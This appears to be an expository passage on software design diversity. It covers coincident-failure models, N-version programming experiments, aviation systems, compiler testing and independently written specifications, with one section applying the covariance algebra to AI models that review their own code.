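Eckhardt and Lee drew both versions from one population. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, let a project manager force diversity by giving the teams different methods, A and B. Each method has its own difficulty function. If the teams work separately, both versions fail on input x with probability θA(x)θB(x), and averaging over inputs gives

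P(both fail) = E[θAθB] = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB).

The last term is the covariance. It is positive if inputs that are hard under method A tend also to be hard under method B, and negative if they tend to be easy under B. When the methods are the same, the covariance becomes the variance and the formula reduces to Eckhardt and Lee's. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative, so two versions written by different methods could in principle fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent.

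This is hard to achieve with forced diversity. Suppose that under each method θ is 0.1 on 1% of inputs and 0 on the rest, though not necessarily on the same 1%. If the hard inputs are the same for both methods, the versions fail together on 100 inputs in a million. If half of them are the same, the versions fail together on 50 in a million, and if none are, they never do. Independent versions would fail together on 1 in a million, so the second method has to make 99% of the first method's hard inputs easy to match independence, and more than 99% to beat it.

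Using a different programming language helps only if it changes which inputs are hard. Programmers are probably as likely to overlook the case of three points on a line in one language as in another. A partial change is still useful, since halving the overlap halves the number of joint failures, even if the failures remain far from independent.

A short piece of algebra shows when mixing methods is a safe choice. The average of (θA − θB)² cannot be negative, and expanding it gives

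E[θAθB] ≤ ½(E[θA²] + E[θB²]).

A mixed pair is therefore never worse, on average, than the mean of an all-A pair and an all-B pair. If a manager has no reason to prefer an all-A pair to an all-B pair, the mixed pair is the rational choice.

The guarantee no longer holds if one method is clearly better. Suppose that programs written by method B fail with probability 0.3 on half of A's hard inputs. Both versions in a mixed pair then fail on at least 150 inputs in a million, compared with 100 for two A versions. Littlewood and colleagues add that mixing methods can increase the failure rate of a two-out-of-three vote even when the methods are equally reliable. Littlewood and Miller found no simple rule for the best mixture in such systems.

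Negative covariance has appeared in data, but rarely in a form anyone could use. Littlewood and Miller calculated a positive correlation from the Knight–Leveson results and a negative one from an experiment with seeded faults, which Littlewood and colleagues concede was rather contrived. Bishop found a clearer mechanism in programs for a nuclear reactor's protection system. When they failed, a function in one program always produced a 1 and the corresponding function in the other always produced a 0. The correct answer to a given input cannot be both 0 and 1, so no input could make both functions fail, but it is hard to see how a manager could have arranged this in advance.

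### The formula for a program and its check

A check is a second author's work too, and the same algebra covers it. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, uses it to analyse AI models that write software and then review or test it. Let b(x) be the probability that the author of a program makes a fault on task x, and let t(x) be the probability that the check misses this fault if it is there. The average is now over programming tasks rather than over inputs to one program. If author and checker work separately on each task, then

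P(a fault escapes) = E[b]E[t] + Cov(b, t).

The covariance is positive when the author tends to err on the same tasks where the check tends to miss things. t includes every kind of miss, both omissions and shared misreadings. Random omissions by the check, unrelated to where the author errs, raise E[t] but leave the covariance at zero.

To measure the dependence, Ghanem proposes a ratio:

ρ = (miss rate on the author's own faults) / (miss rate on faults seeded independently of the author).

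The check's miss rate on the author's faults is E[bt]/E[b]. Its miss rate on faults spread evenly over the same tasks is E[t]. Dividing the first rate by the second gives ρ = 1 + Cov(b, t)/(E[b]E[t]). This ratio is 1 if author and check are independent, above 1 if they tend to fail together, and below 1 if the check is especially good at catching this author's faults.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 tasks have confusing requirements. The author makes a fault in 80 of the confusing tasks and in 20 of the others, or 100 in all. The check misses half of the faults in confusing tasks and catches all the others, so it misses 40 of the author's 100 faults. If a researcher instead seeds one fault in a correct program for each of the 1,000 tasks, the check misses 100 of them, or 10%. Its miss rate is therefore four times as high on the author's faults as on the seeded ones. The author's faults escape on 4%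 of tasks, but multiplying the author's 10% error rate by the check's 10% miss rate on seeded faults would predict 1%.

In this example, the author and the check share no bias. The ratio reaches 4 only because confusing requirements make both more likely to err. So a high ρ does not show that an AI model is especially likely to miss its own mistakes. To isolate the effect of using the same model twice, a researcher would have to compare two checks on the same set of faulty programs, one by the model that wrote them and one by a different model that does equally well on seeded faults.

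The choice of seeded faults matters just as much. If the researcher had seeded more obvious mistakes, such as a charge of £40 instead of £4, the check might have missed only 2% of them. The ratio would then have been 20, even though neither the author nor the check had changed.

Ghanem expects shared training to increase the covariance, because a model tends to classify the patterns it tends to write as normal. Using a second model from another company removes only part of the overlap. Ghanem presents this as a hypothesis, and nobody has yet measured the effect across writing, defending and testing software together.

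Type checkers and proof tools do not learn from training data. Ghanem treats them as independent for the properties they cover, but accepts that they cannot detect a mistake in the specification.

Combining different kinds of check may be a more promising way to get negative covariance than combining different versions. *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques* (Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, 2000) applies the theory to two checks on one program. It uses data from students who looked for faults in simulated railway signalling software, 27 by reading the code and 36 by testing it. Each of two programs contained eight seeded faults, and the researchers recorded what proportion of each group missed each fault.

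In the second program, readers missed 44% of the faults on average and testers missed 49%. If their misses were independent, a reader and a tester would both miss 21.7% of the faults, but the calculated figure was 17.9% because the covariance was −0.038. For example, one fault escaped 94% of the testers but only 15% of the readers. Two readers working separately would both have missed 25.3%, so replacing the second reader with a tester was an improvement, even though testers missed more faults on average. In the first program the covariance was +0.004, so a reader and a tester would both miss slightly more faults than if their misses were independent.

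Sixteen faults is a small sample, and the researchers calculated the joint rates from group averages instead of observing actual pairs. The data also show how one check complements another, not whether a check complements the program's author.

### Who counts as a possible author

These formulas depend on the population from which the programmers are drawn. Eckhardt and Lee allowed it to be either a real group of programmers or the hypothetical set of outcomes from repeating the project many times. The difficulty function describes this population as much as the problem, so changing how people write programs changes which inputs are hard.

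Choosing better authors can improve reliability more than choosing less similar ones. Littlewood and colleagues give a small example with four possible programs and five inputs. A randomly chosen program fails with probability 0.0058, and two fail together with probability 0.0037, about a hundred times what it would be if failures were independent. One of the four programs fails on only one rare input, with probability 0.0005. If a better development process always produced that program, any two versions would be identical and their failures perfectly correlated, but they would fail together less than a seventh as often as two randomly chosen programs.

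The theory covers shared education without any change. Salako and Strigini (2013), in *When does 'Diversity' in Development Reduce Common Failures?*, point out that if all the programmers learned from the same textbooks, their common blind spots appear as inputs with a high θ. The programmers are still separate draws from the population. The same applies to a flawed requirements document, provided that every member of the population works from it.

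A chance event during the project that affects both teams can raise the rate of joint failure without changing how often a single version fails. Suppose the manager answers a question about the requirements and sends the answer to everyone. With probability ½ the answer is clear, and θ on the hard 1% of inputs falls to 0. Otherwise the answer is misleading, and θ on those inputs is 0.2. The average difficulty of a hard input is still 0.1, so a single version fails as often as before. But both versions now fail on a hard input with probability ½ × 0.2² = 0.02 instead of 0.01, so the rate of joint failure doubles from 100 to 200 in a million. The versions' failures are no longer independent even on a given input, because one version's failure is evidence that the answer was misleading, in which case the other version is more likely to fail too.

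Salako and Strigini add a term to the formula for such influences:

P(both fail) = E[θA]E[θB] + Cov(θA, θB) + E[C(X)].

Here C(x) is the covariance on input x caused by chance events that affect both teams. If the manager wrote a separate answer for each team, with the same odds of being clear, C(x) would be zero and the rate would return to 100 in a million. They proved that for two teams working in the same way, replacing a shared influence with two separate ones of the same kind never increases the average rate of joint failure. Removing the influence altogether could increase that rate. A manager who refused to answer questions would keep the teams apart but might leave both with worse programs.

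For AI models, the same distinction separates a new session from a new model. If a developer picks one model at random and runs two sessions, the choice of model is an event that affects both, like the manager's answer. If the developer picks a model separately for each session, each choice affects only one session. By Salako and Strigini's result, two versions should on average fail together no more often when the models are picked separately than when one pick covers both. Training data that all the available models share stays in θ either way, so switching models does not remove its effect.

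This argument compares averages over all the models that the developer might pick, so a particular pair of models could do worse than two sessions of a very good one. When the second session writes a check instead of another version, its difficulty function also differs from the author's. The result then holds only if models that are more likely to err on a task are no less likely to miss the error, which is plausible but has to be measured.

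### Why the theory does not predict how much

When one version fails on 1 input in 1,000, the theory allows the joint failure rate of two versions from the same population to be anywhere between 1 in a million and 1 in 1,000. The rate depends on the variance of θ, which the theory does not determine. The theorems about mixing methods and separating influences are inequalities, so a manager can use them to work out which of two plans is better, but not whether the difference is worth paying for.

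Popov, Povyakalo and colleagues (2014) explain in *Software diversity as a measure for reducing development risk* why an experiment cannot supply the missing number. The Knight–Leveson pairs from different universities failed together about 30 times as often as independence implies, and about 64 times less often than a single version failed. Suppose that better programmers made each version 100 times more reliable. Joint failures would become 10,000 times rarer if the factor of 30 stayed the same, but only 100 times rarer if the factor of 64 did. The two factors cannot both be constant, and there is no theoretical reason to think that either is.

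Measuring θ directly would settle the matter for a given project, but it requires many separately written versions of the same program. Littlewood and colleagues considered this impractical because hardly anyone can pay for dozens of versions in order to use two. AI models have made versions cheap, so a researcher can now have a model write a program several hundred times, run every version on the same inputs, and estimate θ for each input as the proportion of versions that fail on it. The estimate would apply only to that task, model, and set of instructions. It would also depend on having correct outputs to compare against, so it would miss failures caused by a misreading that the researcher shared with the model.

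## Later experiments and working systems with human-written programs

Nobody can calculate in advance how often two versions will fail together, so researchers have to measure it. After 1986, they counted joint failures in navigation software, flight-control software and tens of thousands of entries to an online programming contest. In every controlled experiment that Littlewood and colleagues knew of in 2001, multi-version systems were more reliable on average than single versions. But published estimates of the gain range from a factor of 2 to a factor of 20,000, partly because of arithmetic mistakes.

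### Twenty programs for NASA

In 1985 NASA's Langley Research Center sponsored a study in which 20 two-person teams of graduate students, from four universities, wrote the same navigation program in Pascal. The program had to estimate an aircraft's acceleration from eight accelerometers, and to detect and ignore any that had failed. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) compared single programs with the systems that could be built by combining them.

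*Experiments in fault tolerant software reliability* reports that system testing exposed 61 distinct faults. Only seven appeared in similar form in several versions, but these appeared in as many as 14 of the 20. Most of the seven were trivial, and proper testing would easily have found them. The two difficult ones came from ambiguities in the specification. In *A Practical Implementation of Maximum Likelihood Voting*, Kim, Vouk and McAllister used the programs as they were before acceptance testing, when individual versions failed on 0.4% to 63% of inputs. Five versions each failed on 58% of inputs, which is consistent with a single shared fault. Testing probably removed much of the correlation between failures, because the most common faults were also easy to trigger.

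The finished programs then ran on 920,746 more inputs. Cai, Lyu and Vouk's *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* reports about 21,500 coincident failures in total, with up to eight versions failing at once. Bishop reports that the average voting triple reduced the failure rate of a single version only by a factor of 4. Depending on the operating conditions, 60% to 80% of triples outvoted every failure, while the worst 10% reduced the failure rate by a fifth or less.

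*N-version design Versus one Good Version* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2000) breaks the results down by the state of the accelerometers. The last column below divides the triple's failure rate by 3p² − 2p³, the rate expected if the versions failed independently with the same probability p. The versions differed in reliability, which lowers the rate expected under independence, so the true multiples are somewhat higher.

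| Accelerometers already failed | Another fails during the run | One version fails, per million inputs | Vote of three fails, per million inputs | Gain from voting | Multiple of the independent rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 73 | 17 | 4.3 | 1,100 |
| None | Yes | 472 | 140 | 3.4 | 210 |
| One | No | 38 | 18 | 2.1 | 4,200 |
| One | Yes | 6,387 | 100 | 64 | 0.8 |
| Two | No | 83 | 17 | 4.9 | 820 |
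| Two | Yes | 28,928 | 2,400 | 12 | 1.0 |

Voting helped most where the programs were least reliable. When no accelerometer failed during the run, a version rarely went wrong, but when one did, others often did too.

As in the launch interceptor programs, some of these joint failures came from unrelated mistakes. Bishop describes two different faults in the part of the program that detects broken accelerometers. Either fault makes the program use too many accelerometers or too few, and both tend to do so when an accelerometer's status changes, which causes a burst of joint failures.

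### The same program in Hong Kong

In 2002, 34 teams of four undergraduates at the Chinese University of Hong Kong wrote the NASA program again, this time in C. They used a later specification, in which others had already corrected mistakes. Each version had to pass about 1,200 acceptance tests before Cai and colleagues ran it on 100,000 random inputs.

Thirty of the 34 versions never failed. The other four failed 2, 618, 1,351 and 2,760 times. On 57 inputs, two of them failed together, and no input made three fail. Every joint failure involved version 34, a badly organised program whose programmers had hard-coded some intermediate results to pass particular tests.

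Cai and colleagues did not calculate how many joint failures to expect by chance, but their counts imply about 63. Overall, the versions failed together slightly less often than they would have if their failures had been independent. Some individual pairs were much further from the expected number. Versions 22 and 34 failed together 25 times, when 8 joint failures were expected, and versions 22 and 29 never failed together, when 17 were expected. Only three versions failed more than twice, so these results are weak evidence for independence in general.

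The same counts give a large gain from voting, but a smaller one than was published. Cai and colleagues divided the 57 joint failures by the 5,984 possible triples and concluded that a triple was about 15,000 times as reliable as a single version. However, two versions that fail together defeat all 32 triples that contain them both, so each joint failure must be counted 32 times. With that correction, the average triple fails about 0.3 times in 100,000 inputs, compared with 139 for a single version, a gain of roughly 456 times. A second published estimate, of 900 to 20,000 times, depends on the same step.

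They also give the NASA versions' average failure rate as 6.9%, which would make the Hong Kong programs 50 times as reliable. But they report almost 100,000 failures in the NASA tests, which ran 20 versions on 920,746 inputs. That is a failure rate of only about 0.5%, so the Hong Kong programs were probably closer to four times as reliable.

Five kinds of common fault from the NASA study reappeared 17 years later in Hong Kong, in another programming language. Eleven NASA teams and four Hong Kong teams, for instance, forgot to cut the sensor readings down to 12 bits. The most common related faults in both studies concerned the display, the easiest part of the program, which Cai and colleagues think people neglected because it looked unimportant. But no Hong Kong team repeated the NASA programmers' mistake of dividing by zero when every sensor had failed. Cai and colleagues credit programming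 courses, which by then taught students to guard against such errors, so education may prevent shared mistakes as well as cause them.

### Six languages and a stricter process

The six-language study by Avižienis, Lyu and Schütz (1988) produced flight-control programs for landing an aircraft automatically. Critics of Knight and Leveson cited these programs as a better test. Bishop counts 93 faults, two of which appeared in more than one version. One came from illegible text in the specification and the other from a team not acting on a correction, so neither was a mistake in reasoning.

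Two common faults out of 93 is encouraging, but Knight and Leveson's objection still applies. Without published failure rates, nobody can tell how much voting helped. It is also unclear how much the languages contributed, because the teams also followed a strict process. Across several experiments, Bishop finds fewer faults in programs written in strongly typed languages such as Ada, but little connection between the language and the number of common faults.

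Lyu and a colleague tightened the process further for another set of flight-control programs, written at the University of Iowa with Rockwell. Bishop gives voting results for 12 of these versions. After a first acceptance test, the average triple failed 13 times less often than a single version, or 58 times less often when the voter also corrected wrong intermediate values inside the programs. After a second test, 11 of the 12 versions had no known faults, so every triple had a correct majority.

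That is the best evidence for the critics' claim that a rigorous process helps. But much of the improvement came from the versions having fewer faults of any kind. A developer who used only one of the 12 versions would have had an 11 in 12 chance of getting a program with no known faults.

### Tens of thousands of contest entries

Experiments with a few dozen programs cannot show much about variation between problems. The Online Judge, a website that sets programming problems and automatically tests the answers, had collected more than 2.5 million programs for over 1,500 problems. Van der Meulen and Revilla analysed 36,123 of these programs, all for one problem, and then checked their findings on 89,402 programs for 60 problems in *The Effectiveness of Software Diversity in a Large Population of Programs* (2008).

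*The Effectiveness of Software Diversity* (van der Meulen, 2008) reports that failures of unreliable programs were close to statistically independent. For reliable programs, a pair that compared outputs let a failure through about 100 times less often than a single program failed. Independence would have given a larger gain, a factor of 10,000 for programs that each fail on 1 input in 10,000.

The NASA results follow the same pattern. When programs fail often, they fail together at close to the rate expected if their failures were independent, but when they fail rarely, they fail together far more often than that rate. A designer who measured the correlation between early, buggy drafts could therefore badly misjudge the correlation between the finished versions.

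Pairing programs written in different languages brought a further small gain. Van der Meulen compared C, C++ and Pascal, which are fairly similar, so it is unclear whether less similar languages would do better. Even so, C programmers were more likely than Pascal programmers to get a certain kind of loop wrong, according to *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp, 2023).

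Van der Meulen also tried run-time checks, which test, while a program runs, whether its output is plausible. These helped much less than a second full version, and less consistently, because it was largely luck whether a check matched the faults people had made. This is the weakness of partial checks described earlier as omission.

The contest is a limited model of engineering. The programs are short, many authors are hobbyists, and entrants can revise and resubmit rejected programs. In a 1985 experiment by Anderson and colleagues, professionals wrote the software for a naval command and control system of about 8,000 lines. They used recovery blocks, in which the computer runs one version, checks its output, and tries a second version only if the check rejects the first. Ashmore and colleagues report that recovery blocks handled 165 of 222 potential failures, or 74%. The experimenters believed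 that the mechanism for restoring the program's earlier state caused some of the other failures, so the remaining 26% does not measure correlation between the versions.

Walker and Caglayan used the NASA programs to compare recovery blocks with voting. They found that recovery blocks gained more, as long as the checks failed independently of the programs.

### Several ordinary versions or one good one?

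The average gain from voting justifies paying for several versions only if it exceeds the gain from spending the same money on improving one. Hatton (1997) argued in *N-version design versus one good version* that several versions are the better use of the money, especially where failure is expensive.

Hatton accepted that failures are correlated. His premises were that a voting triple of ordinary versions is still much more reliable than one ordinary version, and that the best available development methods improve a single program by a smaller factor. He also expected the triple's advantage to grow as software improved, though more slowly than it would if failures were independent.

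The case for N-version programming looks strong on the Knight–Leveson figures, in which three versions running together failed 19 times less often than the average single version. A developer with three times the usual budget would have to make one program more than 19 times as reliable to match this. That would be hard to do by testing alone, because testing finds the frequent faults first and each remaining fault causes few failures. Littlewood and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which a third of the faults each caused a failure only about once in 5,000 years of use. Three versions may also cost less than three times as much as one, since they share a specification and can be tested against each other.

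On the NASA figures, though, the average triple was only 4 times better than one version, and one well-funded program might match that. Hatton's conclusion depends heavily on the choice of experiment.

Littlewood and colleagues challenged the expectation that the gain from voting grows as software improves. They imitated a better development process by removing the worst Knight–Leveson programs from the pool one at a time. The gain fell from 19 to 7, then rose unevenly to as much as 92, which broadly supports Hatton. But in the NASA data, the gain tended to be smaller when the programs were more reliable. They acknowledged that neither experiment was designed to answer this question, and concluded that the trend could go either way.

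Another reply is that splitting a fixed budget among three programs gives each about a third of the effort, so each is probably worse than a single program would have been. According to the blog post *N-Version Programming... For the nth Time* (2009), Lui Sha made this argument in 2001 and concluded that one reliable program is almost always the better choice. Sha's argument assumes that more effort keeps improving a program, whereas Hatton's is strongest when more effort no longer helps.

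Bishop treats the choice between a single program and three voting versions as a gamble, assuming that voting works only if at least two of the three versions are free of faults. If each version has a 50% chance of being fault-free, three versions are no safer than one. At 90%, voting reduces the chance of a bad outcome from 10% to 2.8%, and at 99% it reduces it from 1% to 0.03%. In this model, diversity helps most when developers already write good software. The model leaves out the possibility that voting could mask faults that differ between versions, and the improvement that the same money might bring to a single program.

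### Systems in service

Engineers built diverse systems, such as the Airbus A310's slat and flap computers and the Swedish railway signals described earlier, without waiting for this argument to be settled. Taylor, writing before the Knight–Leveson experiment, reported that common faults had turned up in about half of Europe's redundant software systems. This is good evidence that separate teams outside universities make the same mistakes, but the figure doesn't measure how many common faults each system had or how often they would have caused failures.

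The Airbus A320, which entered service in 1988, uses more design diversity than the A310. It has two types of flight-control computer, from different manufacturers and with different processors. Each computer has a control channel, which operates the aircraft, and a monitoring channel, which checks it. The two channels run different programs, so there are four programs in all. If a computer's channels differ by more than a set amount for long enough, it disconnects itself and another computer takes over.

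By the end of 1992 the A320 had flown 1.5 million hours. Ashmore and colleagues mention one case in which the air conditioning broke down and both computers of one type failed because a batch of components was sensitive to heat. The computers of the other type took over. The incident shows the value of different hardware, but it did not involve a software fault. Airbus treated the different programs as an extra precaution and did not use them to justify less careful development.

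Boeing made the opposite decision for its 777. It used different processors and compilers, but decided against separately developed software because keeping the teams apart would have restricted their conversations with the system engineers. Boeing regarded those conversations as an important defence against mistakes in the requirements. It had also learned from an earlier project that separate teams asked so many questions about the requirements that they lost their independence anyway.

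Comparison can itself cause problems, as a serious incident in June 2020 showed. As an Airbus A330 with 87 people on board touched down in Taipei, its three primary flight-control computers shut down at almost the same time. The aircraft lost its automatic brakes, thrust reversers and ground spoilers. The crew braked manually and stopped it about 30 feet (9 metres) before the end of the runway.

The Aviation Safety Network reports that investigators found the two channels in each computer were poorly synchronised. Daniels (2021), in *A real-world Byzantine failure*, explains that the channels therefore read different inputs and disagreed. While the pilot was working the rudder pedals, the difference between the channels' rudder commands grew too large and the first computer disconnected. Control passed to the second computer and then the third, which had the same problem. In effect, all three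 computers raised the same false alarm. The software had been used on more than 8.7 million flights without a known case of this failure.

### Why service records give no correlation

To estimate how strongly two versions' failures are correlated, a researcher needs to know how often each fails, how often both fail together, and how many inputs they have processed. Companies publish little of this data. Even a complete log of disagreements would not be enough, because two programs can disagree when there is a temporary hardware fault or when both answers are acceptable. The log would also omit every case in which both programs gave the same wrong output.

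The other obstacle is that catastrophic failures are rare. By 2001 nobody had reported a catastrophe caused by a design fault in diverse software, which Littlewood and colleagues regard as weak evidence that the method is useful. If the A320's first 1.5 million hours included no catastrophic software failure, the rule for failure-free testing described earlier would give 99% confidence only that the rate is below about 3 per million hours. The regulators' target is about 3,000 times stricter. A single carefully written program might also have run that long without a catastrophic failure.

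### Compilers that disagree

Compilers offer a different kind of evidence. Many organisations have written compilers for the same language for their own reasons, so nobody has to pay for extra versions. A tester can generate a random program, compile it with several compilers, run the results and compare the outputs.

One group of researchers tested C compilers in this way for almost three years and reported about 300 bugs to their developers. The group never saw two independent compilers produce the same wrong result. It had half expected to, because compiler writers learn from the same textbooks, and a subtle mistake in a well-known description of an algorithm could have ended up in all their compilers.

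The researchers' explanation is that most of these bugs lie deep in the optimiser, the part of a compiler that rewrites a program to make it faster. Each compiler does this on its own internal representation of the program, so the detailed problems differ between compilers. In the launch interceptor program, by contrast, most of the difficulty was in the requirements that everyone shared. If this is right, separate authors give more protection against mistakes in matters that the specification leaves to them than against misreadings of the specification itself.

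The tests avoided some of the areas where shared misreadings were most likely, such as the obscure and rarely used parts of the C standard. They would also have missed any mistake that every compiler shared. The researchers replied that they could only add more compilers and hope that one was right, and that behaviour on which all compilers agree tends to become the standard in practice. In one case the standard's authors changed the text to match what most compilers did. Changing the specification to match the programs is reasonable for a programming language, but it would not be acceptable to a shop owner whose programmers had all misunderstood the voucher rule.

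How people respond to a disagreement between programs affects how many faults they find. In a repeat of the reactor-protection experiment, testers examined all three programs whenever any two disagreed, and found 31 of 33 distinct faults. In two other experiments, a fault counted as detected only if a correct majority outvoted it. One detected 18 of 27 faults in launch interceptor programs, and the other detected 123 of 270 in another set of programs. Bishop thinks the stricter rule partly explains the difference, since two programs with the same fault can outvote a correct one.

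### Experiments and service records compared

In an experiment, researchers can measure correlation because they have many versions, run them all on the same inputs and have a trusted source of correct outputs. They can also trace joint failures to their causes. But the gain they measure is specific to the problem, the programmers and the stage of testing. Experiments also can't demonstrate the reliability that airliners need. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that no experiment could justify assuming independence at that level. Showing with 99% confidence that a system fails no more than once in a billion hours would take about 4.6 billion hours of testing without a failure.

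Service records cover real systems and hazards that no experiment included, such as the badly synchronised channels over Taipei. They can show that common faults occur in professional work and that a system of paired programs can run for years, but they rarely show how many failures the second program prevented.

Both kinds of evidence support using a second program as an additional safeguard, but not multiplying failure rates. The main software standard for civil aircraft takes the same position. According to Ashmore and colleagues, the standard says that the degree of difference between versions usually cannot be measured, so developers normally use different versions to add protection beyond the other required work. It also warns that anything the teams share before they separate, including the requirements, remains a source of common errors.

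## Specifications written more than once by people

A mistake in the requirements document affects every team that works from it. If the shop's document gives the free-delivery threshold as £5 instead of £50, every careful programmer will write a program that charges no delivery fee on a £20 order, and the programs will all give the same wrong result. Programmers fill gaps and resolve ambiguities by guessing, and they may guess differently, so the effect of these defects is less uniform. Avizienis nevertheless warned that such defects make teams more likely to introduce related faults, even when the teams work entirely separately.

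Testing removes few specification faults. Bishop describes an experiment at the Karlsruhe nuclear research centre in which programmers wrote three versions of a reactor shutdown program, in three languages, from one specification. Of the 104 faults, 12 came from the specification. Acceptance testing removed only 2 of those 12, compared with 84 of the other 92. A likely reason is that people who write tests rely on the same document as the programmers.

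Some engineers therefore duplicated the specification as well as the program.

### Two authors and one formal language

C. V. Ramamoorthy and colleagues ran the dual-specification project mentioned earlier and published it in 1981. Their pilot software had features typical of programs that protect nuclear power plants. They checked each of the two independently written specifications for internal consistency and against the functional requirements, then compared the two by symbolic execution.

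Symbolic execution replaces particular values with symbols. A tool works out the delivery charge for an order of price p with a voucher worth v, rather than for a £55 order with a £10 voucher. One specification might make delivery free when p − v is at least 50, and the other when p is at least 50. The two formulas conflict for every order of £50 or more that a voucher brings below £50, so a single comparison reveals a whole set of inputs that a tester would otherwise have to find by chance.

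According to Knight and Leveson, Ramamoorthy's group found and repaired specification faults by comparing the specifications. But once the specifications agree, any remaining misreading is in both of them and carries over to both programs. The researchers could not tell how often this happened because they, like those on some other projects, accepted an output as correct whenever the two programs agreed.

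### One author and three notations

John Kelly and Avizienis at UCLA had programmers write 18 versions of an airport scheduling program from three specifications. One was in OBJ, a formal language that defines operations by equations, one was in PDL, a semi-formal language close to program code, and one was in English.

Kelly and Avizienis found 21 related faults. Knight and Leveson, in their reply to their critics, report an average failure rate on the 100 test inputs of 27% for a single version and 20% for a three-version system. If three versions each failed independently on 27% of inputs, at least two would fail on about 18% of them, so the 20% rate is not far from what independence would produce. But the programs were so unreliable that even independent failures would have improved reliability little. The averages also combine all the systems, so they do not show whether versions from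 different specifications failed together less often than versions from the same one.

Knight and Leveson's more basic objection was that the same person had written all three specifications, so their "independence was syntactic only". If that person misunderstood what the airport needed, rewriting the English specification as equations would not correct the mistake.

Suppose half of all readers would wrongly take the shop's £50 to mean the price before any voucher. Two authors working separately would both make this mistake a quarter of the time. One author writing two specifications would make it in both specifications half the time, however different the notations looked. The pair would be no safer than a single specification, and the agreement between them might give the shop owner false confidence. The same applies to an AI model that restates its own specification in a second notation.

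*A Comparative Assessment of System Description Methodologies and Formal Specification Languages* (Avizienis and Wu, 1991) specifies a stack, a pile of items from which a program always removes the newest, in three formal notations. All three specifications cover removal from an empty stack, but they express it differently. The first models the stack as a sequence and allows removal only if the sequence is not empty. The second uses equations, one of which makes the result of removing an item from an empty stack undefined. The third describes which events can happen next, and when the stack is empty the only possible event is adding an item.

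All three notations led the authors to deal with the empty stack. None of the specifications limits how many items the stack can hold. That is normal for a textbook stack, but if a customer's machine had room for only 100 items, all three specifications would omit the same requirement.

A change of notation can still help, because some omissions come from the notation itself and a different one can expose them. Avizienis and Wu report that their group tried to specify part of its own experimental system in a language called Larch. The results were unsatisfactory because Larch could not express timing constraints or concurrent events. The group later specified that part successfully in PAISLey, which could express both. A second notation can let an author record a known deadline that the first could not express, but an author who is mistaken about the deadline will write the same wrong figure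 again.

In *An Empirical Investigation of the Effect of Formal Specifications on Program Diversity*, McVittie, Yamamoto and Kelly (1992) studied nine versions of a communication protocol and cited experimental evidence that the formal language of a specification can strongly affect the resulting program. One programmer may misread an English sentence but understand the equivalent equation, while another may understand only the sentence. Writing the specifications in three notations could therefore make programmers' misreadings less alike, but the programs would still share every mistake made by the specifications' author.

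Avizienis seems to have accepted at least part of this distinction. In 1990 he described the UCLA specifications as "derived together" and contrasted them with the two independent efforts in Ramamoorthy's project. He also proposed combining the two approaches, with independently written specifications in two formal languages.

Separately written specifications are difficult to compare. Ramamoorthy's group used one language, which made a mathematical comparison much easier. Of the formal notations that Avizienis and Wu surveyed, only LOTOS, a language for describing communicating processes, had a tool for checking whether two specifications were equivalent. Bishop thought that, in practice, engineers would use a single good specification method unless they could show that different specifications were mathematically equivalent. Without such a proof, each specification might require something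 slightly different, and the programs could disagree even if every programmer had implemented their specification perfectly.

### Three teams and one customer

The Project on Diverse Software (PODS) tested a mixture of notations with experienced programmers. *PODS*, by Bishop, Esp and colleagues, lists the project's main aims as evaluating diverse software, evaluating a formal specification language called X-SPEX, and comparing high-level with low-level programming languages. The Safety and Reliability Directorate, a British body, acted as the customer and wrote the requirements for a system that shuts down a nuclear reactor when its power rises too high. Three teams each wrote a program to meet those requirements.

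| Team | Specification method | Programming language | Affected by the two common faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central Electricity Research Laboratory, England | Informal | Fortran 77 | No |
| Halden Reactor Project, Norway | X-SPEX | Assembly language | Yes |
| Technical Research Centre of Finland | X-SPEX | Fortran 77 | Yes |

After the programs had passed a common set of acceptance tests, the researchers compared their outputs on about 600,000 test cases and investigated every disagreement. They found only seven faults. Simcox (1988), in a memorandum for Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, attributes six of them to ambiguities or mistakes in the customer's document and one to the formal specification. None came from programming, although the teams introduced two more faults while correcting the others. Bishop instead attributes all seven to omissions and ambiguities in the requirements.

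Five of the seven faults appeared in only one version, so the teams had usually interpreted the defective passages differently. This suggests that separate readers can expose a bad document. The other two each appeared in two versions, and every common fault the comparison found came from a specification. The researchers could find those two because a third program disagreed. They would probably have missed both if they had compared only the Norwegian and Finnish programs.

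Both common faults affected the two teams that used X-SPEX, even though those teams wrote in very different programming languages. This is weak evidence that sharing a notation made the teams think alike. If each fault had been equally likely to affect any of the three possible pairs of teams, both would have affected this pair one time in nine.

Researchers in a follow-up project took early versions of the English and Finnish programs, which contained 15 and 13 known faults, and measured how often each of the 195 possible pairs of faults caused failures on the same input. About 80% of the pairs were independent or nearly so, almost 15% caused simultaneous failures, and 5% never did. Bishop attributes most of the positively correlated pairs to common faults caused by problems in the requirements. The English team had worked informally and the Finnish team in X-SPEX, so using different notations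 did not prevent these problems from causing faults in both programs.

The follow-up also exposed a common fault in the original programs, which the researchers had by then corrected and begun to call "perfect". An incorrect acceptance test had caused the fault. All three programs had to pass the same acceptance tests, which can remove common faults but can also introduce them if a test is wrong.

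### Errors and ambiguities

Two specifications can disagree because one author made an error. Suppose the shop's document promises free delivery on "orders of £50 or more, after any voucher". If one specification makes delivery free only above £50, its author has mishandled an order of exactly £50. Anyone can confirm the error by rereading the document, and only the incorrect specification needs to change.

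If the document specifies free delivery on "orders of £50 or more" but does not mention vouchers, two people writing specifications from it may disagree without either making an error. Rereading the document will not settle the disagreement, because it supports both interpretations. Somebody has to ask the shop owner and then correct the document so that the next reader does not have to guess.

If the authors treat an ambiguity as an error and settle it between themselves, their specifications will agree even if they chose a rule the owner did not want. A majority vote among several authors has the same weakness, since the most natural interpretation may be wrong. Settling the disagreement without the owner removes the only sign of a problem.

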